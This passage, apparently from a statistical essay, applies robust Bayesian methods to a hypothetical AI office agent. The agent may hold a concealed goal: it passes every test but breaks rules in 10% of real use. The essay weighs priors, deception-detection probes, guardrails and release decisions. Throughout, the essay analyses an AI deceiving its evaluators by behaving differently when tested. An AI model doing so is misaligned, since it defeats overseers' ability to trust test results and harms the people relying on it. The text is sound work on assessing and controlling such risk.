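The 2020 draft applies the procedure to the dispute about how an unexpected interest rate rise by the central bank affects output. Giacomini and Kitagawa use quarterly US data from 1965 to early 2006 on interest rates, output, inflation and the money stock. They begin with sign restrictions, which require that for the first two quarters the rise does not lower interest rates or increase inflation or the money stock. They then add zero restrictions, such as the assumption that the rise has no immediate effect on output. The table shows the estimated effect of a rise of typical size on output after two and a half years, in per cent.

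| | Sign restrictions only | Sign restrictions, plus no immediate and no long-run effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with the flat prior | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| 90% credible region with the flat prior | −0.43 to 0.14 | −0.40 to −0.01 |
| Range of posterior means | −0.42 to 0.25 | −0.29 to −0.08 |
| 90% robust credible region | −0.62 to 0.47 | −0.50 to 0.13 |
| Lowest probability that output falls | 1.3% | 74.9% |
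| Contribution of the flat prior | 48% | 38% |

With sign restrictions alone, output probably falls under the flat prior, but another prior that fits the data equally well would reduce the probability of a fall to 1.3%. With the two extra restrictions, the probability is at least 74.9% whatever the prior over rotations. A researcher could not have learned this lower bound from the single-prior result. The single-prior interval in the second column excludes zero, which many readers would take as good evidence of a fall, but the robust region includes zero, as do all the robust regions that Giacomini and Kitagawa report.

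The results still depend on which restrictions the researcher believes. Suppose the researcher imposes the sign restrictions and also assumes that the central bank does not react immediately to output. If the researcher adds that output does not react immediately to the bank, the range of posterior means after one quarter is −0.09 to −0.06. If the researcher adds instead that the bank has no long-run effect on output, the range is 0.02 to 0.25. The sign of the mean therefore depends on the added restriction, whichever prior over rotations is used. The procedure covers all priors that satisfy the restrictions, but the range can still be wrong if a restriction is false.

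The unrevisable prior matters less in some models. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies the procedure to a model of the oil market. For the effects of a disruption to oil supply, the range of posterior medians tends to be narrow, and the robust intervals are similar to the standard ones, because the model's restrictions leave little room for the prior to affect the results. After clean tests, by contrast, conclusions about the office agent's goal still depend entirely on the unrevisable prior.

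### Probabilities for the identified set itself

Kline and Tamer's method puts a prior only on the reduced-form parameter, so the same numbers mean something different. Under their method, 99.75% is the probability that unlimited tests would leave the concealed goal possible. Under full ambiguity, 99.75% is the highest probability that the system has the concealed goal. The two statements are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is identical.

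*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) extends this method to problems in which the reduced-form parameter is a curve. For example, an office agent might break rules more often when it handles larger payments, so its violation rate in tests would be a function of the amount. Researchers have usually sorted such data into bins, which can lose information and make the identified set too wide. Tamer and Walker instead put a prior over smooth curves, update it on the data and compute the identified set for each curve drawn from the posterior. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the resulting distribution concentrates around the true identified set. They describe the work as preliminary.

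They also help detect false assumptions. For some values of the reduced-form parameter, the identified set is empty, meaning that nothing satisfies all the assumptions. If the posterior probability of an empty set is high, the assumptions conflict with the data. For example, we assumed earlier that the office agent has the same violation rate in accounts and payroll. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10 of 100 accounts tests and none of 100 payroll tests. With a flat prior on each test rate, the probability that no shared rate is possible is about 99%, so the developer should drop the assumption.

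If the agent instead passes all 200 tests, as it would with the concealed goal, the probability of an empty set is only about 2%, and we do not learn from the warning that the assumption is false.

When the set is empty, Tamer and Walker say researchers can report a pseudo-identified set, which contains the values that come closest to satisfying the assumptions. They take no position on whether researchers should. An assessor who reported this set would have to explain that the assumptions had failed, because it is never empty and could look like an ordinary result.

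### Whether full ambiguity reconciles the two camps

Giacomini and Kitagawa reconcile Bayesian and frequentist inference in large samples, under the conditions of their theorems. They say they are not arguing for several priors over one. Manski and defenders of a single prior disagree about what to report, and both sides could object to full ambiguity.

A follower of Manski could object that the procedure keeps a prior on the reduced-form parameter φ. Giacomini and Kitagawa reply that this prior's influence disappears as data accumulate, and that allowing several priors for φ could prevent the results from converging. The office agent illustrates how the influence disappears. If an assessor starts with 20% on φ = 0 instead of 70%, the highest probability of the concealed goal after 20 clean tests is 41% instead of 87%. After 100 tests, it is 97.7% with the 20% prior and 99.75% with the 70%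 prior, and after 200 both exceed 99.9%.

This reply fails if the prior gives no weight to the true value of φ or to values near it that have similar identified sets. Suppose the assessor lists a visible proxy goal for every violation rate above zero and puts a flat prior on φ from 0% to 100%. The intended and concealed goals are possible only at φ = 0, and a flat prior gives any exact value zero probability, so every prior in the set gives the concealed goal zero probability. After 10,000 clean tests, the assessor would report an expected violation rate in use of 0.01%, with no range around it, even if the true rate in use were 10%.

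The convergence theorem excludes this case, because the identified set does not change continuously at φ = 0. But an assessor who ran the calculation without checking the conditions would get false assurance from a prior that looks neutral. One remedy is to give φ = 0 some probability of its own, as the worked example does. Another is to allow for systems that have a concealed goal and occasionally slip up in tests, so that the concealed goal remains possible at low positive rates.

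Bayesians have the opposite complaint, that full ambiguity discards what people know. Even if researchers had found concealed goals in only two of a thousand similar systems, the posterior range for the next one would still be 0% to 99.75%. Baumeister and Hamilton argue in *Inference in Structural Vector Autoregressions When the Identifying Assumptions Are Not Fully Believed* that researchers can justify posterior probabilities by defending the prior information behind them. An assessor with good audit data could defend a prior this way, and would lose the benefit of the data by reporting only the range.

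How serious the complaint is depends on what the set of priors represents. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) treats it as the state of mind of a decision-maker who allows many ways of dividing belief within each identified set. Full ambiguity describes hardly anyone's beliefs, because the set includes one prior under which every system with a perfect record certainly has a concealed goal and another under which certainly none does. Giacomini and Kitagawa instead derive the set from the model and do not present it as anyone's opinion. They recommend reporting the range alongside or instead of the single-prior result, and argue that even a researcher with a credible prior can use the range to communicate with people who have different priors. On this reading, the first assessor could report 14.2% and add that the tests alone allow anything from 0% to 99.75%.

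That leaves open which of the two figures should guide a decision. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses full ambiguity to choose policies because the choice then does not depend on the prior that data cannot revise. But Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, concede that a single prior and full ambiguity are both extremes, and that either can poorly represent what a researcher knows. An assessor who knew about the two concealed goals in a thousand systems might be unable to defend a concealed share of exactly 0.2%, but would have good reason to reject one of 99%.

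## Narrowing the set of priors

An assessor who can reject a concealed share of 99%, but cannot defend any exact figure, needs a set that contains more than one prior but not every possible prior. Statisticians have several ways to build such a set. Each requires different input from the assessor, and some fail when a system behaves differently in tests and in use.

### An agreed interval

The simplest method is to put limits on the concealed share. Suppose the developer, an outside auditor and a regulator disagree about the share but all accept that it lies between 1% and 20%. The posterior probability of the concealed goal rises with the share, so calculating it at 1% and 20% gives the full range. After 100 clean tests, with the earlier prior of 70% on φ = 0, this probability is 99.75% of the share, so it ranges from 1.0% to 19.9%. The expected violation rate in use is between 0.11% and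 2.0%, compared with 0.013% to 9.99% under full ambiguity.

The three parties do not have to agree on how likely each share inside the interval is. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that people find it easier to state a class of priors than a single one, according to Giacomini and colleagues' survey of robust Bayesian analysis. But the parties do have to defend the interval's two limits. Published estimates run from 0.1% to 25%, so an interval of 1% to 20% excludes the estimates of some informed people at both ends.

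Using an interval means treating its limits as certain, like the firm assumptions that narrow a bound, so no later evidence about the goal can bring back the shares it excludes. Someone who thinks the share is *probably* between 1% and 20% therefore needs a set that also allows for shares outside that range.

### A benchmark with some arbitrary weight

A contaminated set starts from a benchmark prior, which is the assessor's best guess, and mixes in a fixed amount of something else:

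prior = (1 − ε) × benchmark + ε × any other prior

The number ε is the weight the assessor gives to the possibility that the reasoning behind the benchmark is wrong. Suppose the benchmark is the first assessor's concealed share of 1/7 and ε is 10%. If the other prior assigns the concealed goal a probability of 0, the share is 0.9 × 1/7, or 12.9%. If it assigns a probability of 1, the share is 12.9% + 10%, or 22.9%. The posterior range after unlimited clean tests is 12.9% to 22.9%.

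The upper end can never be lower than ε. If auditors had found two concealed goals in a thousand similar systems, an assessor might expect a concealed share of 0.2%. With the same 10% of arbitrary weight, the range would be about 0.2% to 10.2%. It seems fair that, to claim a share below 1%, this assessor would have to be more than 99% confident in the comparison with those thousand systems.

The assessor can also restrict how the arbitrary weight is distributed. In some versions that Giacomini and colleagues survey, the other prior must be chosen so that the combined prior has a single peak. Here the assessor might say that even if the benchmark is wrong, the concealed goal is no more likely than the intended one. The upper end would then be 12.9% + 5%, or 17.9%.

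These figures apply the contamination only to the concealed share and leave the prior on φ unchanged. If the arbitrary 10% could go anywhere, clean tests could increase its share. Suppose the benchmark is the first assessor's full prior of 60% intended, 30% visible proxy and 10% concealed. If all the arbitrary weight goes to the concealed goal, that goal starts at 19%. Unlimited clean tests then eliminate the 27% that the mixture gives to the visible proxy, and the concealed goal rises to 26%. Giacomini and colleagues, in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, give this sort of distortion as one reason to keep a single prior for whatever the data can reveal. Otherwise the set may include priors that fit the data badly, and the range then reflects those priors as well as the real ambiguity.

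### A neighbourhood of the benchmark

Both methods so far allow priors that jump to an extreme. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* instead admits only priors that are close to the benchmark, and measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the benchmark share is *b* and another prior has share *c*, the divergence of that prior from the benchmark is

*c* × ln(*c*/*b*) + (1 − *c*) × ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *b*)).

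It is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart. The set contains every prior whose divergence is at most a chosen radius, λ. For a benchmark of 1/7:

| Radius λ | Concealed shares in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% to 19.5% |
| 0.04 | 5.5% to 25.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% to 31.9% |
| 1.95 or more | 0% to 100% |

A radius of zero gives the single prior, and a large radius gives full ambiguity unless the benchmark assigns the concealed goal a probability of exactly zero. In that case, any prior that gives the goal some probability is infinitely far from the benchmark, so no finite radius includes it. A contaminated set includes some such priors at any contamination level above zero.

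Giacomini and colleagues admit that the radius λ has no scale that people can readily interpret. One way to give it meaning is to imagine learning the true goals of a number of systems. With a benchmark share of 1/7, a radius of 0.04 admits a share of 25%. If the real share were 25%, evidence from the goals of 50 systems would typically favour 25% over 1/7 by odds of about 7 to 1. A radius of 0.04 thus admits priors that a sample of a few dozen known goals could begin to distinguish from the benchmark.

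They recommend choosing the radius indirectly. The assessor picks a quantity about which something is roughly known, computes the range of its prior mean for several radii, and takes the radius whose range best fits that knowledge. The quantity can differ from the one the assessor cares about, because they prove that the worst-case expected loss is the same whether the neighbourhood covers every unidentified quantity or only the one that determines the loss. For example, an assessor with no direct opinion about concealed shares might still expect a system with a perfect record to break rules in at most 2.5% of situations in use. That corresponds to a share of 25%, and so to a radius of 0.04.

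Their economic example shows why a benchmark deserves only partial trust. Baumeister and Hamilton had reviewed earlier studies of how strongly labour supply responds to wages, and chose a prior with 90% of its probability on elasticities from 0.1 to 2.2. Those studies support the range, but not the prior's specific bell-shaped curve (a Student's *t*) or its assumption that the responses of supply and demand are independent.

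With more than two possibilities, the least favourable prior in a neighbourhood multiplies the benchmark probability of each value by a factor that grows exponentially with the harm at that value. For example, a flat benchmark prior on the violation rate in recognisably real situations implies an expected violation rate of 5% in use after unlimited clean tests. A neighbourhood of radius 0.04 around that prior gives expected rates from about 4.2% to 5.8%, while full ambiguity gives 0% to 10%.

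A neighbourhood suits an assessor who trusts the general shape of the benchmark but doubts its details. Contamination is a better fit if the assessor thinks the whole argument for the benchmark might be wrong, which is closer to the debate about AI goals. Either kind of set can be built to meet the condition that *Partially Identified Ambiguity* places on priors used for decisions.

### Conservative claims from reliability engineering

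Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars have a similar difficulty. They need to claim very low failure rates from tests that produce few failures or none, and the rate they can claim depends heavily on the prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that assessors can rarely make a safety claim with certainty. Engineers have since developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the part of a prior that the evidence supports and then calculates the worst prior consistent with it.

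Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor who updates by Bayes' rule in the usual way has to specify a complete distribution, and chooses most of its details for convenience. A partial statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand" is easier to justify, for example from experience with similar projects.

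Take the simplest case. An assessor is 90% confident that a system's failure rate *x* is exactly zero, and will not say how the other 10% is spread over higher rates. The system passes 100 independent trials. Writing "avg" for an average over however the 10% is spread, the expected failure rate is

0.1 × avg[*x*(1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰] ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × avg[(1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰]).

This exceeds some number *m* only if the average of (*x* − *m*)(1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰ exceeds 9*m*. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the worst prior puts the whole 10% on a single failure rate. The remaining step is to find that rate.

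| Failure rate that gets the 10% | Expected failure rate after 100 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.009% |
| 1.03% | 0.039% |
| 5% | 0.003% |

A very low failure rate would cause few failures, and a high one would probably have caused a failure in the 100 trials. The worst rate is in between, at about 1.03%, which gives an expected failure rate of about 0.0004. No prior that puts 90% probability on a rate of zero gives a higher figure. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for an assessor who is confident that the rate is below some small target, and the case here is the limit as that target goes to zero.

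The worst prior for one question isn't necessarily the worst for another. Suppose the assessor wants the probability that the failure rate is above 0.1%. The worst prior puts the 10% probability just above 0.1%, where the trials are least likely to expose it, which gives an answer of 9.1%. Reusing the earlier prior, which puts the 10% at 1.03%, gives 3.8%. That looks conservative but is too low by more than half. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the worst case for another quantity, the probability that the software will run without failure in future.

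With this method, good prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing required. To claim with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a widely cited frequentist calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 69 million if prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than humans is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

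All of this assumes that the trials are representative of actual use. The assumption, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) state it in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, is that each observation comes from a stable pattern of operation and is independent of the others. They also find that records that omit the type of each failure can make a supposedly conservative claim dangerously optimistic. Their example is a safety monitor in a car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. A log might record four errors in 50,000 decisions but not whether the monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake.

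The office agent breaks the assumption more thoroughly. If it has the concealed goal, its failure rate is zero in tests and 10% in use, so the 0.039% figure describes its behaviour in tests, not in use. If the assessor is 90% confident that the agent has the intended goal, the worst case puts the remaining 10% on the concealed goal. The expected violation rate in use is then 1%, about 26 times the figure from the standard calculation. A further 900 clean tests would reduce the standard figure to about 0.004% but leave the 1% unchanged, because an agent with the concealed goal passes every test.

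Zhao and colleagues consider testing in one setting and use in another. A car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a fatality, and the company wants to make the same 95% claim about City B. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe in B, the company needs no test miles there. It needs about 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

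More driving in City A helps at first, but with 80% confidence it eventually makes things worse. The worst prior includes a car that is almost perfect in A and just fails the standard in B, so an extremely long clean record in A becomes evidence for that car. Clean tests raise the probability of the concealed goal in the same way. But the company can drive cautiously in City B, while the office agent's developer can do nothing equivalent before release.

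### A bound that drops implausible hypotheses

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) also look for a worst case, but among hypotheses instead of priors. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, they propose a guardrail that blocks an AI's action if the risk of harm is too high. Since nobody knows which hypothesis about the world is true, the guardrail uses the highest risk implied by any reasonably plausible one.

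One way to decide which theories are plausible is to rank them by posterior probability and choose a cut-off α. A theory stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. After 100 clean tests, the first assessor assigns 85.5% to the intended goal, 14.2% to the concealed goal and 0.25% to the visible proxy. For the concealed goal, the fraction to compare with α is 14.2 ÷ (85.5 + 14.2), which is again the concealed share of 1/7.

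| Cut-off α | Goals kept | Highest violation rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Intended | 0% |
| 5% | Intended, concealed | 10% |
| 0.1% | All three | 10% |

Lowering the cut-off from 20% to 5% changes the bound from complete safety to the worst rate in the example. The 5% cut-off would drop the concealed goal for the second assessor, whose concealed share is 1.4%. More clean tests would not change either result.

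Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays in the set throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the *prior* probability of that theory. Suppose the assessor wants 95% assurance (δ = 5%) even if the system has the concealed goal. The cut-off α must then be below 0.5% with the first assessor's prior of 10% on that goal, and below 0.05% with the second's prior of 1%. Any cut-off that low keeps the concealed goal in the set permanently, so the bound is valid but stays at 10%, the same as in the prior-free calculation.

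The paper acknowledges the underlying problem. It describes two theories that differ only in whether "harm" means that harm occurred or that somebody recorded it. As long as the recording works, no data favour either theory, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. A small enough cut-off keeps both theories, so a cautious system could avoid tampering with the record.

In their simulations, an agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. The guardrail seldom intervened when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent, but when α was near 0 it blocked almost every action, so the agent survived and earned little reward. When an action really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated that chance if the cut-off was high.

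*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum essay, objects that the bound guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing from the list or has a prior probability of zero. It argues that checking whether the list is adequate amounts to solving the original safety problem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the condition and add that, with independent observations, the posterior would at least settle on the listed theories whose predictions come closest to the truth. This helps little with the office agent, because the theory that best predicts what it does in tests may be badly wrong about what it does in use.

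### Evidence that separates the two goals

Intervals, contaminated sets and neighbourhoods become more useful when the assessor has evidence that can distinguish the intended goal from the concealed one. Suppose researchers have a probe that reads a system's internal states, like the method imagined earlier. It misses 20% of concealed goals and falsely flags 5% of systems with the intended goal.

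A clean result then has probability 0.2 under the concealed goal and 0.95 under the intended one, so it divides the odds of a concealed goal by 4.75. An alarm has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05 respectively, so it multiplies those odds by 16. The table shows how each result changes the sets above, as they stand after unlimited clean tests.

| Set of priors | Before the probe | After a clean result | After an alarm |
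|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 1% to 20% | 0.2% to 5.0% | 14% to 80% |
| Contamination, ε = 10% | 12.9% to 22.9% | 3.0% to 5.9% | 70% to 83% |
| Neighbourhood, λ = 0.04 | 5.5% to 25.0% | 1.2% to 6.6% | 48% to 84% |
| Full ambiguity | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

For the parties who agreed on a range of 1% to 20%, a clean result lowers the upper limit to 5.0%. An alarm multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the pessimist's probability from 20% to 80% and the optimist's from 1% to 14%. This leaves them further apart than before, though they would still agree that the system has become far more suspect.

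### Why full ambiguity does not learn

The last row of the table shows a known weakness of what statisticians call vacuous sets, which allow every probability from 0% to 100%. Bayes' rule cannot move the priors that give the concealed goal a probability of 0% or 100%, unless the evidence is impossible under them. This resistance to evidence is called inertia.

Removing the two extreme priors does not help if the set still includes every share strictly between 0% and 100%. Any posterior the assessor would like to rule out still follows from some prior in the set. A prior share of 99.8% becomes about 99% after one clean probe. After ten independent clean probes, a prior share even closer to 100% would still give 99%. Clean probes update each prior in the set at the normal rate, but the range of the whole set never narrows.

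Almost any limit solves this problem. Suppose the assessor accepts only that the concealed share is at most 99%. One clean probe lowers the upper end to about 95%, and five independent ones lower it to about 4%. An assessor who can't defend a limit of 20% may well be able to defend one of 99%, and with strong enough evidence the weaker limit works nearly as well.

Learning from the probe requires some prior view about the concealed share, whether the assessor forms the set of priors before or after the probe becomes available. If the assessor forms it afterwards, and unlimited probing could separate the two goals, the goal itself would become part of φ and the full-ambiguity procedure would require a *single* prior over it. The assessor would go from allowing every concealed share to having to state one exactly. An interval is a modest way to state a prior view about the share.

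### How well anyone knows the error rates

The probe's error rates were assumptions, and researchers would have to estimate the real ones by testing the probe on models with planted goals. Suppose the probe misses 10 of 50 planted goals. The 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is then about 10% to 34%. If the true rate were 34%, a clean result would reduce a share of 20% to about 8%, instead of 5%.

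Published studies are further from a usable rate than that. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them its objective. Three teams found the objective, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. This is good evidence that auditors can sometimes uncover a hidden objective. But three successes out of four are compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. No team examined a harmless model, so the exercise gives no false-alarm rate.

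Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of a Llama model. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence.

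These are rates per response, but the calculation for the office agent needs rates per system. If false alarms were independent, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1% per response would flag 63% of harmless systems at least once over 100 responses. A probe for deceptive statements could also miss the concealed goal, however accurate it is on lies, because an agent with that goal fills in its forms correctly during a test and may tell no lie while doing so.

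Nobody knows whether such rates carry over to goals that arise by accident. Researchers who plant a goal choose what it is and how the model learns it, and either choice could make the goal easier to find. The assessor can treat the miss rate for accidental goals as another unknown and set an upper limit on it. If the limit is 60%, three times the 20% for planted goals, a clean result changes the interval from 1% to 20% into 0.2% to 13.6%. If the limit is 95%, a clean result could be as likely under the concealed goal as under the intended one, so the upper end would stay at 20%.

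## Deciding whether to release the system

Suppose the developer of the office agent has run enough clean tests to rule out the visible proxy goal and has worked out a range for the concealed share. The developer can now release the agent or hold it back. Releasing it earns 1 (a million dollars, say) if the agent has the intended goal and loses 20 if it has the concealed goal. Holding it back earns 0 in both cases.

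### The break-even share

Write *c* for the concealed share. The expected payoff of release is

(1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−20) = 1 − 21*c*.

This is positive if *c* is below the break-even share of 1/21, or about 4.8%, and negative if *c* is above it. In general, if release gains *G* under the intended goal and loses *L* under the concealed one, the break-even share is *G*/(*G* + *L*).

The figure depends on the agent's job as well as its goal. If the agent only booked meeting rooms, and a concealed goal could cause a loss of at most 2, the developer could accept a concealed share of up to 33%. If the agent paid invoices and could lose 200, the limit would be about 0.5%. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly argues that people can reasonably delegate particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI system if its accuracy or reach brings large enough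 gains. It also proves that delegating every problem requires near-perfect alignment.

The loss of 20 is itself an estimate. It depends on how much damage each violation does and how soon the developer would notice and withdraw the agent.

### Choosing with one prior or none

A developer with a single prior can choose the action with the higher expected payoff. The two assessors have seen the same tests and accept the same payoffs, but this rule leads them to different decisions. The first assessor's concealed share was 1/7 after the clean tests, which gives release an expected payoff of −2, so the developer should hold the agent back. The second assessor's share was 1.4%, which gives release an expected payoff of 0.70, so the developer should release it.

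A clean result from the probe described earlier lowers the first assessor's share to 3.4%. This raises the expected payoff of release to 0.29, and both assessors now favour release. The first assessor changes position only because the probe's miss rate is assumed to be 20%. If the rate is above 28.5%, the share stays above 1/21 and the first assessor still opposes release. The hypothetical trial described earlier did not rule out rates up to 34%. A loss of 30 instead of 20 would also reverse the decision.

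A developer who finds no prior credible needs a different rule. Manski describes two that treat every remaining possibility alike. One is maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoff is −20 for release and 0 for holding back, so the developer holds back.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available in the same circumstances. If the agent has the concealed goal, releasing it earns 20 less than holding it back, so release has a regret of 20. If it has the intended goal, holding it back forgoes a gain of 1. The largest regret is 20 for release and 1 for holding back, so the developer again holds back. (If the developer could release the agent for part of its intended work, minimax regret would favour releasing it for 1/21 of that work.)

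The two rules can lead to different decisions. If the loss from a concealed goal were only 0.5, maximin would still favour holding back, because the worst outcome of release would be −0.5 and the worst outcome of holding back would be 0. Minimax regret would favour release, because the largest regret would be 0.5 for release and 1 for holding back.

If a developer applies either rule to the two goals after seeing the results, the probe does not help, because even ten clean results would not rule out the concealed goal. The developer would hold back every system with these payoffs and a perfect test record.

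### The same rules over a set of priors

Suppose instead that the developer starts from the three parties' agreed range of 1% to 20%, which a clean probe reduces to 0.2% to 5.0%. We can apply both rules to this range by replacing the payoff under each goal with the *expected* payoff under each prior.

The expected payoff of release falls from 0.96 at the low end of the range to −0.05 at the high end. Maximin favours holding back, because its payoff of 0 is better than the worst payoff of release, −0.05. Minimax regret instead compares how much worse each action can do than the best action under the same prior. Release does worse than holding back only when the share is above 4.8%, and then by at most 0.05. Holding back does worse when the share is below 4.8%, by up to 0.96, so minimax regret favours release.

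| Rule, after a clean probe | Release | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff, share of 3.4% | 0.29 | 0 | Release |
| Maximin over the two goals (worst payoff) | −20 | 0 | Hold back |
| Minimax regret over the two goals (largest regret) | 20 | 1 | Hold back |
| Maximin over shares of 0.2% to 5.0% (worst expected payoff) | −0.05 | 0 | Hold back |
| Minimax regret over the same shares (largest regret) | 0.05 | 0.96 | Release |

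The last two rows use the same set of priors but lead to opposite choices, because only minimax regret counts what the developer gives up by holding back. Under maximin, the developer holds back if release is even slightly worse than holding back under one prior, however much better it is under the others.

A little algebra shows how each rule uses the range. Let *a* be its lowest share and *b* its highest, with the break-even share somewhere between them. Maximin favours release only if *b* is below 1/21, so *a* plays no part. Minimax regret favours release if 21*b* − 1 is less than 1 − 21*a*, which is the same as

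(*a* + *b*)/2 < 1/21.

A developer using minimax regret therefore makes the same choice as someone whose single estimate of the concealed share is the midpoint of the range, here 2.6%. This may disappoint anyone who adopted a set of priors because they could not defend a single one. Maximin does not use the midpoint, but it can mean giving up a large expected gain to avoid a very small expected loss. With a range of 0.2% to 4.77%, a developer using maximin would still hold the system back to avoid an expected loss of 0.002.

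Small changes to the range can reverse the choice under either rule. If the parties had set their upper limit at 19% instead of 20%, a clean probe would have reduced it to 4.7%, and maximin would have favoured release. The wider range of 0.2% to 13.6%, which allowed for a miss rate of up to 60%, has a midpoint of 6.9%, so minimax regret would favour holding back. For the contaminated set (3.0% to 5.9%) and the neighbourhood (1.2% to 6.6%) from the earlier probe calculation, maximin favours holding back and minimax regret favours release, as with the interval.

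### Two ways to measure regret

The last row of the table measures regret against the best action under each prior. A developer could instead measure it against the action that would be best if the agent's goal were known. With a concealed share of *c*, the expected regret is 20*c* for release and 1 − *c* for holding back. Over the range of 0.2% to 5.0%, the largest expected regret is 1.000 for release and 0.998 for holding back, so this measure narrowly favors holding back.

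At a share of 5%, holding back is hardly better than release, so release has a regret of only 0.05 on the first measure. Its regret is 1.00 on the second measure, because someone who knew the goal would have avoided the whole loss of 20 in the one case in twenty where it occurs. The first measure seems fairer for judging a decision made without that knowledge, because the second also counts the loss that comes from not knowing the goal, which neither action can remove.

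A developer with a single prior makes the same choice whether it minimises expected regret or maximises expected payoff. Release has lower expected regret than holding back exactly when 20*c* is less than 1 − *c*, which again means a share below 1/21.

Kitagawa and Martinalli use the second measure in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, where a central bank chooses a path for interest rates to keep inflation and output close to their targets. The data only set-identify the effects of the bank's policy. A robust Bayes rule takes the worst case in the identified set for each value of the reduced-form parameters, averages these worst cases over the posterior, and chooses the interest-rate path with the smallest average. The worst case can be either the largest loss or the largest regret.

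A drawback of using the loss is that the bank can do nothing about the part that comes from future shocks and the economy's existing course. A worst case based on loss therefore tends to pick out conditions in which the economy does badly whatever the bank does. Regret subtracts the smallest loss achievable in each set of conditions, so the unavoidable part cancels.

The same thing could happen to a software developer. Suppose that in a normal year, holding a product back would cost 5 in lost contracts and releasing it would cost nothing. In a recession, release would cost 1 and holding back would cost nothing. The worst cases are −1 for release and −5 for holding back, so maximin favours release. Now suppose the developer also counts the 100 it would lose in a recession whatever it decided. The worst cases become −101 for release and −100 for holding back, so maximin favours holding back.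 The largest regret is 1 for release and 5 for holding back in both calculations.

Kitagawa and Martinalli also test what Manski calls as-if optimisation, in which a decision-maker picks a best estimate and acts as if it were true. In simulations, its median expected regret was almost eight times that of a Bayesian rule when the bank changed rates by surprise, and about three times when the bank announced its path in advance. For the office agent, as-if optimisation would mean assuming that the agent has the most probable goal. Someone who gives the concealed goal a probability of 40% would then assume the intended goal and release the agent, although the expected payoff is −7.4.

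### Delegating to an AI of unknown alignment

Someone who finds maximin too cautious can also give some weight to the best case, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) applies this idea to an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. In the paper's model, a designer must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient earns 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating earns 0. The designer knows how often treatment helps in each group, such as an age group, but not which members it would help. The AI can use further information, such as medical images, to tell these patients apart.

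An aligned AI uses that information to maximise the designer's payoff, and a misaligned one to minimise it. The designer also doesn't know how informative the images are. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the images are as useful as possible for choosing patients well. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the images are as useful as possible for choosing patients badly. The designer weights the worst case by η and the best case by 1 − η, and maximises the weighted sum.

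The designer has two safeguards. The designer can fix the share of each group that the AI must treat, so that the AI chooses only which patients within each group to treat. The designer can also restrict the AI's information so that it cannot identify patients who are especially likely or unlikely to benefit.

Suppose treatment helps 4/9 of the patients in a single group, and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the designer lets the AI use any information and has it treat 4/9 of the group, an aligned AI would treat exactly the patients who benefit, for a value of 4/9 per member of the group. A misaligned one would treat only patients who don't, for a value of −4/9. The weighted sum is −1/9, so the designer would do better to treat nobody.

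Now suppose the designer restricts the AI's information so that every subgroup it can identify has at least a 1/3 chance of benefit, and has it treat only 1/6 of the group. An aligned AI can still find patients who will all benefit, and earns 1/6. A misaligned AI picks patients of whom only 1/3 benefit, the lowest share the restriction allows, and earns 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3), or −1/18. The weighted sum is now 1/36, so the designer gains by using the AI.

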